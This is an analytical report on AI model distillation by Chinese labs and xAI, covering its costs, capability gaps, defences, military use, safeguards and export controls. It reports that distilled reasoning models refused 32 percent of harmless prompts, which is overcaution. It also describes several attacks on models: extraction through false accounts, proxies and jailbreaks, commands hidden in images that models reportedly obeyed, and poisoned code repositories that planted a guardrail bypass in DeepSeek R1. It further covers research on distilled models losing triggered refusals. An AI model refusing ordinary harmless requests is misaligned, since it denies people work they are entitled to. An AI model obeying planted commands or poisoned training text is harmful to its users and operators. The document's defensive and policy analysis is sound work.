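The assumption of 2,000 tokens may also be too low. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000, which is reasonable if Claude was writing software over many steps, and estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together, most of it MiniMax's. He thought this could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, since Olmo 3's whole fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats his estimate as the total for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and argues that even divided among the three it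 would exceed R1's fine-tuning set "by orders of magnitude". An equal third would be 8 to 21 times as large, which is closer to one order of magnitude. The three companies also didn't take equal shares, and on Lambert's assumption DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, less than R1's set.

Lambert expected DeepSeek's use of Claude to have a negligible effect on its next model, and guessed that a small team had done it as an experiment. This seems right, particularly because the requests were split between several purposes. The case that distillation matters to a company's products is much stronger for MiniMax and Alibaba, if Anthropic's counts are accurate and most of the traffic was distillation.

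### What a distiller saves

The answers are cheap to buy. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, DeepSeek's 300 million tokens would cost $4,500 and Alibaba's 57.6 billion would cost $864,000. Using Lambert's figure for the longest exchanges, Alibaba's cost would rise to about $11 million, which a large company can still afford.

The main alternative to distilling from a model is to collect training data from people. American labs pay firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to have experts in mathematics, medicine or finance solve problems and write down their reasoning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the American company Zyphra, calls this distilling from humans, and says Chinese labs distil from models instead because it is vastly cheaper and nearly as good. Zyphra also distils from models. If this is right, distillation mainly spares followers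 an expense that the leading labs have already paid, which fairly describes those labs' complaint.

A company that distills another's model must still pay for reinforcement learning, the most expensive part of modern post-training. In reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts, and Lambert points out that generating these attempts takes most of the computing power and that another company's model can't do it. The Zyphra developer similarly argues that distilled examples give a model a start on a new kind of problem, and that the big improvements come afterwards. The hard work at that stage is building varied practice tasks and stopping the model from cheating on them.

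Some published savings are much larger, but they don't apply to a rival company. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) cites one lab that matched and beat reinforcement learning with about a tenth of the computing time. The method requires the teacher's feedback on every token the student generates, which Claude and GPT customers don't normally get.

Distillation probably saves a follower the most time where the leader's advantage is newest. Lambert's example is CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics on which American labs are far ahead. A follower that has never trained a model on such problems could buy a first set of worked answers and skip months of false starts. But it can't begin until the leader sells access to a capable model, and it then has to do its own reinforcement learning. Distillation therefore shortens the wait between the leader's release and the follower's,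 but does much less for a developer that wants to be first.

### How large the gap is now

Measures of the gap between American and Chinese models disagree, partly because they use different units. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in reporting a small gap, but Bloomberg's figures also show the gap narrowing.

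The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a wider gap when it tested DeepSeek V4 in April. It put the model about eight months behind the best American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The two results are compatible because a model can score only a few percent lower than the leader on an easy test and still be where the leader was eight months ago.

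Other analysts compare open-weight models with closed ones as a rough substitute for comparing Chinese models with American ones, since most leading open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI found that open models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Lambert also thinks Chinese labs' approach to benchmarks makes them look somewhat closer than they are.

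The gap also varies by skill. When the British institute and CAISI (2026) had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

So the best Chinese models are probably between four and eight months behind overall, closer on popular tests and further behind on some others.

### Why a shrinking gap doesn't show its cause

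A US official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. The two people close to Chinese developers who disputed this also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner told the Senate that distillation was unlikely to be the sole or primary factor, and that public information doesn't show how large its role is. She also cited leaks unrelated to distillation. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and took details of how it develops its technology, and in April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor. She didn't say that the stolen material from either breach had reached a Chinese lab.

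CNAS makes the best case for the officials' view. It argues that competitive, well-funded companies wouldn't run such elaborate campaigns without benefiting, since that would be "a remarkable strategic error". It cites a Fudan University researcher who said Chinese companies must stop relying on shortcuts. It also notes that China has fewer firms selling expert-written data, so its labs may depend on American models for it.

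These are good reasons to think distillation helps, but they aren't strong evidence that it helps a lot. The answers cost so little that a company would buy them even for a modest improvement.

CNAS acknowledges that it would be difficult to measure the effect of distillation more precisely. An analyst would have to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. Nobody outside the companies has the base model or the data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't help much either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming than in abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this if programming skill is easier to extract, but Chinese companies with limited money and chips may also have worked hardest on the skills that sell. The Decoder reads Kimi K3's weak hacking results as support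 for the distillation allegations, but either explanation fits those results.

The history of the gap is also hard to interpret. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, another Washington policy group, tracks the gap on an index that Epoch AI compiles from more than 50 benchmarks. It was about 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025, when R1 came out, and 9 points in November 2025. In July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 were 5 points apart. The American agencies date DeepSeek's campaign to late 2024 and say it contributed to R1, so the low point in January 2025 fits their account. But the gap then tripled during a year in which, according to the same agencies, the campaigns spread to more companies. American labs may have sped up, and the gap might have been wider without distillation. SCSP warns that a narrowing gap doesn't prove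 distillation caused it.

Part of the disagreement is about what "main reason" means, because distillation can supply most of a lab's fine-tuning data and still be replaceable. Suppose a Chinese lab takes nine tenths of its fine-tuning examples from Claude. If Anthropic cut it off tomorrow, the lab could hire experts, use an open-weight teacher, or start reinforcement learning without any worked examples. DeepSeek used the last method to train R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, to reason, although the Zyphra developer calls the result less efficient and "slightly wonky".

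The replaceable part of what distillation provides matters most for a competitive advantage, because it affects how far behind the leading labs their rivals would be without distillation. The Zyphra developer doubts that a cut-off would slow Chinese labs much. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects a temporary setback that would hurt independent labs more than big technology companies with their own data. Both accounts assume that China could quickly build its own supply of expert data. That is plausible because China has plenty of experts, but CNAS is right that China's expert-data industry is small today, and even a year's delay would be very valuable to an American lab.

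tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into what comes from China's own talent, chips and data and what comes from the United States. The American part includes smuggled chips, espionage and purchased training environments as well as distillation. They single out distillation partly because it may be easier to fix than the others. That is a sensible reason to work on it first, and it doesn't require distillation to be the main cause of anything.

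The present evidence best supports Toner's view that distillation speeds up particular steps for companies that were already good at building models. The stronger official claim might still be true, but it rests on an assessment that outsiders can't check.

### Whether a lab can protect its lead

The labs' simplest defence is to hide the reasoning. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine ways of altering a teacher model's answers before a student model trains on them. When the teacher gave only final answers, the student's score on competition mathematics fell from 67.8 to 31.4 percent. Its programming score didn't fall, because a finished program already contains most of the reasoning behind it. Hiding the reasoning therefore does little to protect a lab whose customers mainly want code.

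Almost nothing else in Jiang's tests worked. Rewording the answers made no consistent difference. Replacing 30 percent of them with plausible wrong ones left the student model about as good at mathematics and code, and slightly worse at conversation. A provider that did this to everybody would sell its customers wrong answers and gain very little protection. The result also casts doubt on the security agencies' advice to subtly alter answers for suspected distillers.

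*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) reports more success from rewriting the teacher's reasoning to be bad training material while keeping the answer correct. This cut students' accuracy by up to 61.3 percent without making the teacher less accurate. The method can also plant a hidden association that shows up in any model trained on the text. This watermark could give a provider evidence, missing from account logs, that a finished model was trained on its outputs, though it doesn't stop distillation.

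Diao and colleagues went after the use of many accounts. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a hundred accounts that ask the same thing normally get a hundred different answers, which make good training data. Under their defence the provider links the random choices across accounts. In the simplest version, every account's first request gets the same random choices, every second request gets the same, and so on. A customer with one account notices nothing. A distiller with $K$ accounts that each send $T$ requests ends up with only $T$ different answers instead of $KT$. The bound on how much worse the student does on new questions than on its training questions then shrinks in proportion to

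$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} \quad \text{instead of} \quad \frac{1}{\sqrt{KT}}$$

With 100 accounts, that bound is ten times larger. Real customers ask different questions, so the full method links only requests with similar meanings. The student models in the mathematics and programming tests got worse, as intended. A distiller who asks about a wide enough range of topics should lose less.

These are laboratory results against distillers who mostly didn't try to adapt. Jiang's distiller, for instance, asked each question once and trained on whatever answer it got. A real company can filter the answers, combine those of several teacher models, or repair a damaged student model with its own reinforcement learning.

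Detection is also limited because each company sees only part of the traffic. Customers can reach Claude through Amazon's cloud service, and CNAS notes that Amazon promises not to share their requests with the model's developer. A distiller that divides its work between Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI may look like an ordinary customer to each of them. CNAS wants the companies to share the warning signs they find. Stricter screening would catch more distillers, but Toner warned that it would also flag legitimate customers.

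Lambert thinks it is almost impossible to stop distillation completely while a model is on sale through an API. A lab could keep its best model for its own products, but it would lose the customers who build on that model. It also couldn't take back what competitors have already distilled from its earlier models. CNAS points out that once one Chinese company has absorbed a skill and released an open-weight model, every other developer can learn from that model freely. Defences can make distillation slower and more expensive, which may gain the leader a few months, but they can't make its lead permanent.

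### xAI as a test case

Most explanations of Chinese distillation start from a shortage of chips caused by American export controls, which xAI never faced. In 2024 it opened a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia chips, and its parent company, SpaceX, now has enough computing power to rent some to Anthropic. If xAI still distilled OpenAI's models, distillation must be a useful shortcut even for developers who can buy all the chips they want.

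A lab that starts late lacks years of expert-written examples, user feedback and experience with training recipes, and chips don't directly supply any of these. Lambert calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute for anyone", and his own team at the Allen Institute used other models' outputs to build Olmo 3. Zyphra distils because it is cheaper than hiring experts. Musk's admission adds a much richer company to these examples and supports the leading labs' belief that their outputs are valuable to competitors. It is also evidence against the idea that distillation is mainly a substitute for chips.

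The test depends on when xAI used OpenAI's models, but Musk gave no dates. If xAI used them only for the first version of Grok in 2023, it did so before the Memphis site existed and may have been short of computing power as well as data.

Musk ranked xAI behind its main American competitors and the Chinese open-weight models. If he was right, plenty of chips and some distillation were not enough for xAI to catch the leaders in about three years, which is evidence against the view that distillation is more or less enough to produce a frontier model. The Chinese developers he placed ahead of xAI had fewer chips, which would mean that they distilled more, distilled more skilfully, or were better at the rest of the work. Musk's ranking is only rough evidence, because he had a reason to make xAI look small at that trial.

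We can't tell from the rankings how much distillation helped Grok. If Grok trails GPT, the gap might have been twice as large without OpenAI's outputs, or it might have been the same. If Grok came first on some test, the reason could be xAI's own reinforcement learning, which it has the chips to run. Measuring the effect of distillation would require comparing versions of Grok trained with and without the OpenAI material. xAI's engineers may well have done this, because developers routinely check whether a new dataset helps before they keep it.

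## Is distillation a national-security problem?

Distillation could endanger national security even if it isn't theft and the leading labs can afford the lost business. American officials and companies usually make three claims at once: that abilities distilled by Chinese companies reach China's government and army, that distilled models lack the originals' safeguards and spread freely once somebody publishes their weights, and that distillation helps China get around export controls on advanced chips. Anthropic made all three in its February 2026 announcement. Each claim rests on different evidence and could be true even if the others were false.

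### Does distilled ability reach the Chinese military?

There is good evidence that the Chinese state uses models from some of the accused companies. Just Security cites dozens of procurement contracts from the People's Liberation Army (PLA) for systems built on DeepSeek's models. CNAS identifies one user as Unit 61716, which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan and has worked with a Chinese firm on a system that uses DeepSeek. Chinese law also obliges companies to cooperate with the security services, so a developer might not be able to keep the military from using its model, and it can't stop anyone from using a model whose weights it has published.

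The companies with the closest ties to the state are not always the ones accused of the most distillation. SCSP found documented state use or research for DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, but only indirect ties for Moonshot and MiniMax. Yet MiniMax allegedly took far more from Claude than DeepSeek did. The national-security argument fits Alibaba best, since it has documented state users and the largest alleged campaign. But the alleged campaign took place in the spring of 2026, so it can't have improved any version of Qwen that state bodies had adopted before then. SCSP also cautions that its diagram of the route from an American API to Chinese state systems is "not a traced chain for every model".

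Chinese research papers give a more direct view of what military and security researchers do with American models. Reuters reported in July 2026 on a review of more than 80 papers and patents. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, describes papers of this kind for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. Here are four of Cheung's examples:

| Researchers | Teacher model | What they made |
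|---|---|---|
| Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police | OpenAI's InstructGPT | A model trained on step-by-step reasoning, with weak answers corrected by hand |
| A PLA unit, possibly in the Rocket Force | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | Small models that summarise computer code |
| North University of China, which grew out of the weapons industry | Claude | A text classifier, proposed for monitoring social media |
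| The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group | Large security models, apparently Chinese | Small models that recognise faces inside street cameras |

The American models in these examples are mostly old and the tasks are narrow. InstructGPT dates from January 2022, before ChatGPT. The PLA unit reported that its small models summarised code about as well as GPT-3.5, but a good open-weight model could probably do that today. Cheung's footnotes seem to mix up the paper on the Claude classifier with two others, and the best-fitting title is about sorting text on limited hardware.

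Cheung says Chinese journals take one or two years to publish, so the experiments used models from 2023 and 2024 and show only the minimum that China can do now. That is reasonable, since researchers who distilled GPT-3.5 in 2024 have probably tried something better since, but the papers don't show how much better. A code summariser is not evidence that a military laboratory has copied a frontier model's ability to plan a cyberattack. Cheung says distillation's role in Chinese AI "is not decisive, but it is problematic".

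Narrow models can still do harm. A face-recognition model small enough to run inside a camera may be more useful to the police than a more capable one that needs a data centre. However, Cheung found that most of the public-security research involves distilling Chinese models. Cheung argues that many of those models were partly distilled from Western ones, and cites tests in which Qwen-Max called itself Claude and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. A model could also learn such answers from ordinary web pages.

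Some of Cheung's other examples aren't about copying a model's abilities. In one, researchers hid written commands in pictures of tanks and warships, and GPT-4o and two versions of Claude reportedly obeyed them. Cheung presents another paper as a way to avoid detection in distillation attacks, but its title and Cheung's own footnote describe a way to hide tampering with a model that several parties train together. These papers show that military researchers are studying how to attack AI systems, which is a separate security concern.

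In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) links stolen American technology to Iran, which he says used weapons systems powered by Chinese AI against American forces. He cites a newspaper article whose headline is about Chinese firms that market intelligence on those forces. He doesn't trace any of the technology to distillation.

The PLA could have downloaded American models even if Chinese companies had never distilled one. An article by Cheung in the collection by Hope, Ma and colleagues (2024) covers China's adaptation of Meta's open-weight Llama models for military and security use. Without distillation, the PLA would also have had Chinese models, though perhaps weaker or later ones. The military harm from distillation is therefore the difference between the models the PLA has and those it would have had anyway, and nobody has measured that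 difference.

Distillation probably makes little difference to some military work. A unit that writes propaganda for Taiwanese readers needs fluent text, which many models can supply. But models are improving at hacking so quickly that a few months can matter. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, Kimi K3 solved 33.3 percent of the tasks, and its successor, released three months later, solved 81 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). CNAS worries about state-linked hackers such as Volt Typhoon, which has already infiltrated American critical infrastructure. If distillation gave such a group a model like this even three months earlier, the damage could be serious.

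Toner warned the Senate that focusing too narrowly on distillation could draw attention away from other threats to American AI companies, such as theft of the model file itself. She cited a 2024 analysis by the research organisation RAND, which found many areas where the companies could improve their security immediately.

### Do distilled models lose their safeguards?

Anthropic wrote that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using AI to develop bioweapons or carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI told the House committee much the same and named biology and chemistry as high-risk areas, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*.

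Developers train commercial models to refuse certain requests. They also run separate programs that check requests and answers, and they can suspend users. A distiller can't copy those checks or suspensions, because they aren't in the model's answers. Refusals appear in the answers only when somebody asks for something forbidden. A distiller seeking a model that programs well sends programming problems and collects the solutions, so its dataset contains hardly any refusals.

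*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) shows that a distilled model can fail to inherit its teacher's refusals. The researchers trained teacher models to refuse whenever a hidden trigger appeared, which they did almost every time. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited some of their benchmark performance but little of this habit. Students trained on the teachers' probabilities, which outsiders can rarely access, inherited substantially more of it. The trigger is an artificial substitute for a dangerous request, but both are rare and absent from ordinary questions.

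Distillation can also weaken a student model's existing tendency to refuse harmful requests. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless tasks made several families of models more useful but also more likely to comply with such requests. The experiments trained only a small set of added parameters. The researchers expect a similar effect, perhaps of a different size, when a developer retrains the whole model.

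Distillation can make a model less safe even when the dataset is meant to teach safety. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to make models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Only 3.1 percent of the jailbreaks worked on the teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini. The student models became easier to jailbreak after training on its answers, and the researchers suspect that distillation magnified the teacher's few failures.

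Other results are mixed. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares distilled reasoning models with ordinary instruction-following ones. The distilled models were more cautious in some tests, sometimes needlessly. In one privacy test, they leaked information 49.7 percent of the time, against 96.5 percent for the ordinary models. In a test of moral judgement, they refused 32 percent of harmless prompts, against about half a percent for the ordinary models.

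A developer can also distil safety behaviour into a model on purpose. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher model altered to refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The student models learned its safety behaviour but still answered harmless requests.

Anthropic's view that distilled models are "unlikely" to keep safeguards therefore seems about right for a developer that only copies abilities. But a company decides what its own model will refuse. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to avoid those subjects. If so, DeepSeek used distillation to add restrictions, though for censorship.

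Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI ran the clearest test of an accused company's model in July, on Moonshot's Kimi K3. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) or attack a simulated network. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and the testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own once given initial access. The testers turned off the outer safeguards on the American models they tested to measure those models' full ability, so the test doesn't compare the two countries' safeguards. It also can't show that distillation weakened K3's safeguards, because Moonshot may never have trained K3 to refuse such work.

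The same results are more reassuring in another respect. On a benchmark of 41 flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser, K3 scored 32 percent and never gained full control of the target, while the leading American models gained it on an average of 20 of the 41. The Decoder suggests that Claude's filters may be responsible. They block advanced hacking requests, so a dataset made from Claude's answers would contain few examples of advanced hacking. If so, safeguards may keep some of the most dangerous abilities out of a distilled model, even though distillation can't copy the safeguards themselves.

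Moonshot's next model casts some doubt on how far that protection goes. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the open release would not add to what freely available models can do. The table gives the scores Constantin reported from Moonshot's own test.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
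| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the cyberattack material left in | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The removal raised the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the released version still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. Much of a model's hacking ability apparently comes with general skill at programming and long tasks. A distiller could therefore learn a good deal about hacking from harmless code, whatever Claude's filters block.

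Moonshot's decision also counts against the idea that Chinese developers don't care what happens to their models. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) connects it with growing fears of AI-powered hacking. The company gave up some performance on a test where DeepSeek's open model now beats it. This precaution suits an open release better than a trained refusal, because users can remove a refusal fairly easily, but to restore a missing skill they have to find the material and train the model on it.

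Releasing a model's weights openly creates a larger problem than distillation. UK AISI points out that once the weights are published, anyone can remove the model's safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them, and the developer can't withdraw the model. The same is true of an open-weight model from Meta made without distillation. Distillation adds to the danger only to the extent that it makes the published model more capable.

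Safeguards can also fail for reasons unrelated to distillation. Mahmood describes a Western researcher who planted text in public code repositories, which DeepSeek collected and used to train R1. After R1's release, the researcher could use the text to bypass its guardrails.

### Does distillation undercut export controls?

The US restricts sales of advanced chips to limit Chinese developers' computing power. Just Security puts the American share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74 percent and China's at 14 percent. If a Chinese company can buy answers from an American model and train its own model on them, it benefits from American computing power, and the restriction becomes somewhat less effective. CNAS adds that the answers are produced on American computers, which leaves the Chinese company's own scarce chips free for other work.

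Anthropic makes this argument, but it also says that "executing this extraction at scale requires access to advanced chips", and concludes that distillation is a reason to keep the chip controls rather than evidence that they have failed. This seems to conflict with the first argument, which treats distillation as a way around a chip shortage.

Collecting the answers takes almost no computing power on the Chinese side, because Claude runs on chips in Anthropic's or its partners' data centres. Training on them takes some, but a rough estimate suggests that it isn't much. DeepSeek's V3 used 2.8 million hours of work by Nvidia H800 chips, according to Deccan Chronicle, and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Alibaba's alleged campaign comes to 57.6 billion, at 2,000 tokens per exchange. If a model of V3's size trained on all of them once, and the cost rose in proportion to the number of tokens,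 it would need

$$\frac{57.6 \text{ billion}}{14.8 \text{ trillion}} \times 2.8 \text{ million} \approx 11{,}000 \text{ chip-hours}$$

A thousand chips could do that in eleven hours. Even at 25,000 tokens per exchange, they would finish in less than six days. If "extraction" means only collecting the answers and fine-tuning on them, Anthropic's statement is hard to accept.

The argument makes more sense if it covers everything a company needs to turn the answers into a competitive product. The company needs a strong base model, and must then run reinforcement learning and serve millions of users. CNAS argues more carefully that chips limit how well Chinese developers can absorb distilled outputs and how widely they can deploy the resulting models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* is consistent with this. It describes the model as Kimi K3 with substantially more computing power spent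 on post-training, mostly for reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects.

The two claims can both be true only if chips and distilled answers work together in a particular way. The invented scores below show a lab's ability with few or many chips.

| | No distillation | Distillation, if chips help a lab use the answers | Distillation, if chips can replace the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab with few chips | 50 | 60 | 65 |
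| Lab with many chips | 70 | 90 | 75 |
| Ability that a chip shortage costs | 20 | 30 | 10 |

The lab with few chips improves in both distillation columns, so distillation weakens the controls' effect on the American lead. In the middle column, though, the chip shortage holds the lab back more than it would without distillation, so the government has a stronger reason to keep the controls. This is Anthropic's position. In the last column, a lab with plenty of chips can produce good training data itself and gains little from a teacher model, so distillation makes the controls matter less.

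Reinforcement learning is a reason to favour the middle column, because distilled examples give a model a start but the training that follows needs many chips. xAI's apparent use of OpenAI's models is weak evidence for the same column, if xAI kept using them after it had plenty of chips. However, nobody has measured the effect at the scale of a frontier model.

Anthropic also uses distillation to answer the most obvious objection to chip controls, which is that Chinese progress shows they don't work. It says that progress depends in significant part on American models. This may be true, but it makes the policy hard to test, because supporters can credit the controls if Chinese models fall behind and blame distillation if they catch up. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes the accusations as part of an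 effort to use security to exclude competitors, and notes that Anthropic's announcement also made the case for chip controls. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in weaker Chinese rivals, but that doesn't make its argument about computing power any less sound.

Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, gave the House committee a more moderate account. He said export controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but are only a partial solution. He lists distillation among several ways that Chinese labs keep up, along with more efficient models, smuggled chips and computers rented abroad. He also thinks the controls have sped up China's efforts to make its own chips. Chinese chips had 41 percent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone held at least 90 percent before 2023.

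Some of the progress that officials attribute to distillation may have come from chips that US export controls were supposed to keep from Chinese labs. A senior US official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, and Kratsios later alleged that Moonshot had access to restricted Nvidia chips. US policy has also been inconsistent. In January 2026 the Trump administration eased its review of exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese commercial buyers, according to Just Security. A government can reasonably weigh trade against security, but it then has to explain why Chinese companies may buy these chips but not access to Claude.

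### What Musk's admission changes

Musk's testimony barely affects the claims about China's military and about export controls. xAI is an American company, it can buy advanced chips legally, and nobody suggests that it passes OpenAI's abilities to the PLA. CNAS limits the term "adversarial distillation" to work done for a foreign adversary or for organisations under its control, so by that definition xAI could not have committed it, however it got OpenAI's answers. Just Security likewise says that the government's case doesn't depend on the American labs' commercial innocence.

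There is one indirect connection. The US security agencies say DeepSeek trained on the outputs of Grok 4, among other models. If Grok had been trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, DeepSeek could have acquired some of their abilities through Grok, without sending requests to OpenAI. An American company that distils a competitor and guards its own model poorly would then put the competitor's abilities at risk as well as its own. CNAS noted in June that xAI did not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group that other American labs use to share warnings about distillation.

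The claim about safeguards should apply to Grok as much as to Kimi, because it doesn't depend on nationality. In February 2026, Democratic senators led by Jon Ossoff and Chris Van Hollen wrote to Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, about his department's decision to deploy Grok on its networks. They cited Grok's record of promoting Holocaust denial, spreading racist ideologies and generating deepfake child pornography.

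This bad record fits the theory that a student model learns its teacher's abilities but not its safeguards. It fits equally well with other explanations, such as that xAI may have chosen looser rules or tested Grok less carefully. Answers from a text model can't explain the images, and Musk didn't say which versions of Grok were distilled from OpenAI's models. The best-known trace of OpenAI in Grok, a 2023 refusal that cited OpenAI's policy, is a safeguard that did carry over.

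Grok's record is therefore weak evidence that distillation removes safeguards, but it shows that an American developer can release a model with serious safety failures. If officials object to Kimi because its safeguards are poor, they have the same reason to object to Grok, whether or not either model was distilled. The remaining difference is that xAI controls access to Grok through its own API, so it can add a filter or suspend a user, whereas Moonshot can do neither for someone who has downloaded Kimi's weights.

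The Pentagon's use of Grok also mirrors the complaint about the PLA, because a model partly distilled from a competitor has reached a military. But that complaint is about foreign armies, so it gives Washington no reason to object to the Pentagon using Grok. The senators objected because they doubted that Grok was safe.

Distillation can be a security threat without being theft, or the reverse. Suppose a Chinese defence laboratory downloads an American open-weight model, under a licence that allows it, and distils it into a small program that searches for flaws in power-station software. The laboratory has taken only what the owner offered, but the US government has an obvious reason to worry. If an American start-up instead uses deceptive prompts to extract hidden reasoning from one of OpenAI's models, and trains a booking assistant for dentists on it, the assistant threatens nobody's security,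 though OpenAI might have a good trade-secret claim.

The security argument can therefore hold even if the companies struggle to prove theft. But officials who make that argument can't call distillation theft in place of giving evidence that it threatens security. They need to show that distillation gives China's military or other dangerous users something significant that they couldn't soon get from Chinese research, smuggled chips or the open-weight models that American companies publish.

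## Are xAI and the Chinese labs being judged by different standards?

On 23 April 2026 the White House warned federal agencies about foreign companies that distil American models. A week later Musk testified that xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's. The charge of a double standard goes like this:

1. xAI and the Chinese companies did the same thing in the respects that matter.
2. Companies that do the same thing deserve the same treatment.
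3. Washington and the leading American labs condemn the Chinese companies and tolerate xAI.
4. Therefore Washington and the labs apply a double standard.

Most people would agree that similar cases should be treated alike, but they disagree about whether xAI's case is similar to the Chinese labs' and whether anyone has tolerated what xAI did.

### How alike the cases are

The table sets what Musk's testimony established about xAI beside what American providers and agencies allege about the six Chinese companies.

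| | xAI | The accused Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Used OpenAI's models to train its own; unknown whether it used answers, grades or both | Collected answers and reasoning, and had American models grade answers |
| Permission | Unknown, though OpenAI's terms make it unlikely | None; OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell access in China |
| Concealment | Unknown | False accounts and resellers |
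| Scale | Unknown | From 16,000 requests in one campaign to 28.8 million exchanges in another |
| Purpose | To build a commercial competitor | To build commercial competitors, often released as open weights |
| Nationality | American | Chinese |
| Evidence | A sworn admission by the company's head, without details | Detailed accusations from unpublished records, and some Chinese research papers |

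Broadly, xAI and the Chinese companies used the same technique for the same purpose. But officials say they object to covert, unauthorised distillation on an industrial scale, and Musk's testimony doesn't show whether xAI's distillation was any of those things.

The gap matters most for concealment. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe Chinese companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk, sharing them among teams of developers, and reaching American models through a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". When a provider blocks one route, their software switches to another. They also check the quality of the answers to detect tampering by the provider. If xAI did anything like this, the two cases are very similar. If its engineers just paid for an API account in xAI's name, they probably broke a promise to OpenAI but did not hide who they were.

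Some writers obscure this difference by including deception in the definition of distillation. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) describes distillation as a process that works by "using false accounts". By that definition, Musk didn't admit to distillation, because Savitt never asked him about accounts. It is clearer to use "distillation" for the technique and treat the false accounts as a separate wrong.

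The evidence against xAI is more direct than the evidence against the Chinese companies, but less detailed. Musk, the head of xAI, said under oath that it distilled OpenAI's models, so nobody has to rely on a competitor's logs to believe it. Among the Chinese companies, only Alibaba comes close to such an admission, because its own researchers published a paper about training small models on OpenAI's answers. But the accusations against the Chinese companies include dates, counts and methods, none of which Musk gave.

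So no one has proven that the cases are alike or that they differ. OpenAI may be able to settle the question from its own records if xAI used accounts that OpenAI can identify.

### Where the White House draws the line

The April warning was NSTM-4, a memorandum from Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI* reports that he accepted distillation as a valid part of AI development. He objected to "surreptitious, unauthorized distillation campaigns", in a passage Asia Times quotes, and said the people behind them used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, along with jailbreaks that expose proprietary information. He also conceded that the resulting models don't match the originals' full performance.

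This description combines a kind of conduct with a kind of culprit. An American company could distil a competitor's model surreptitiously and without permission, but the memo is about foreign entities, mostly in China. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* lists the four things the government undertook to do:

- share information with American AI companies about the methods and the actors involved
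- help those companies coordinate their defences
- develop best practices with industry for finding and stopping large campaigns
- explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable

Only the last of these could hurt a distiller, and it doesn't cover xAI. The memo also sets no penalties of its own. But xAI could benefit from the memo as an American developer whose models need protection. The September advisory treats xAI as one, listing Grok among the models that Chinese companies distilled.

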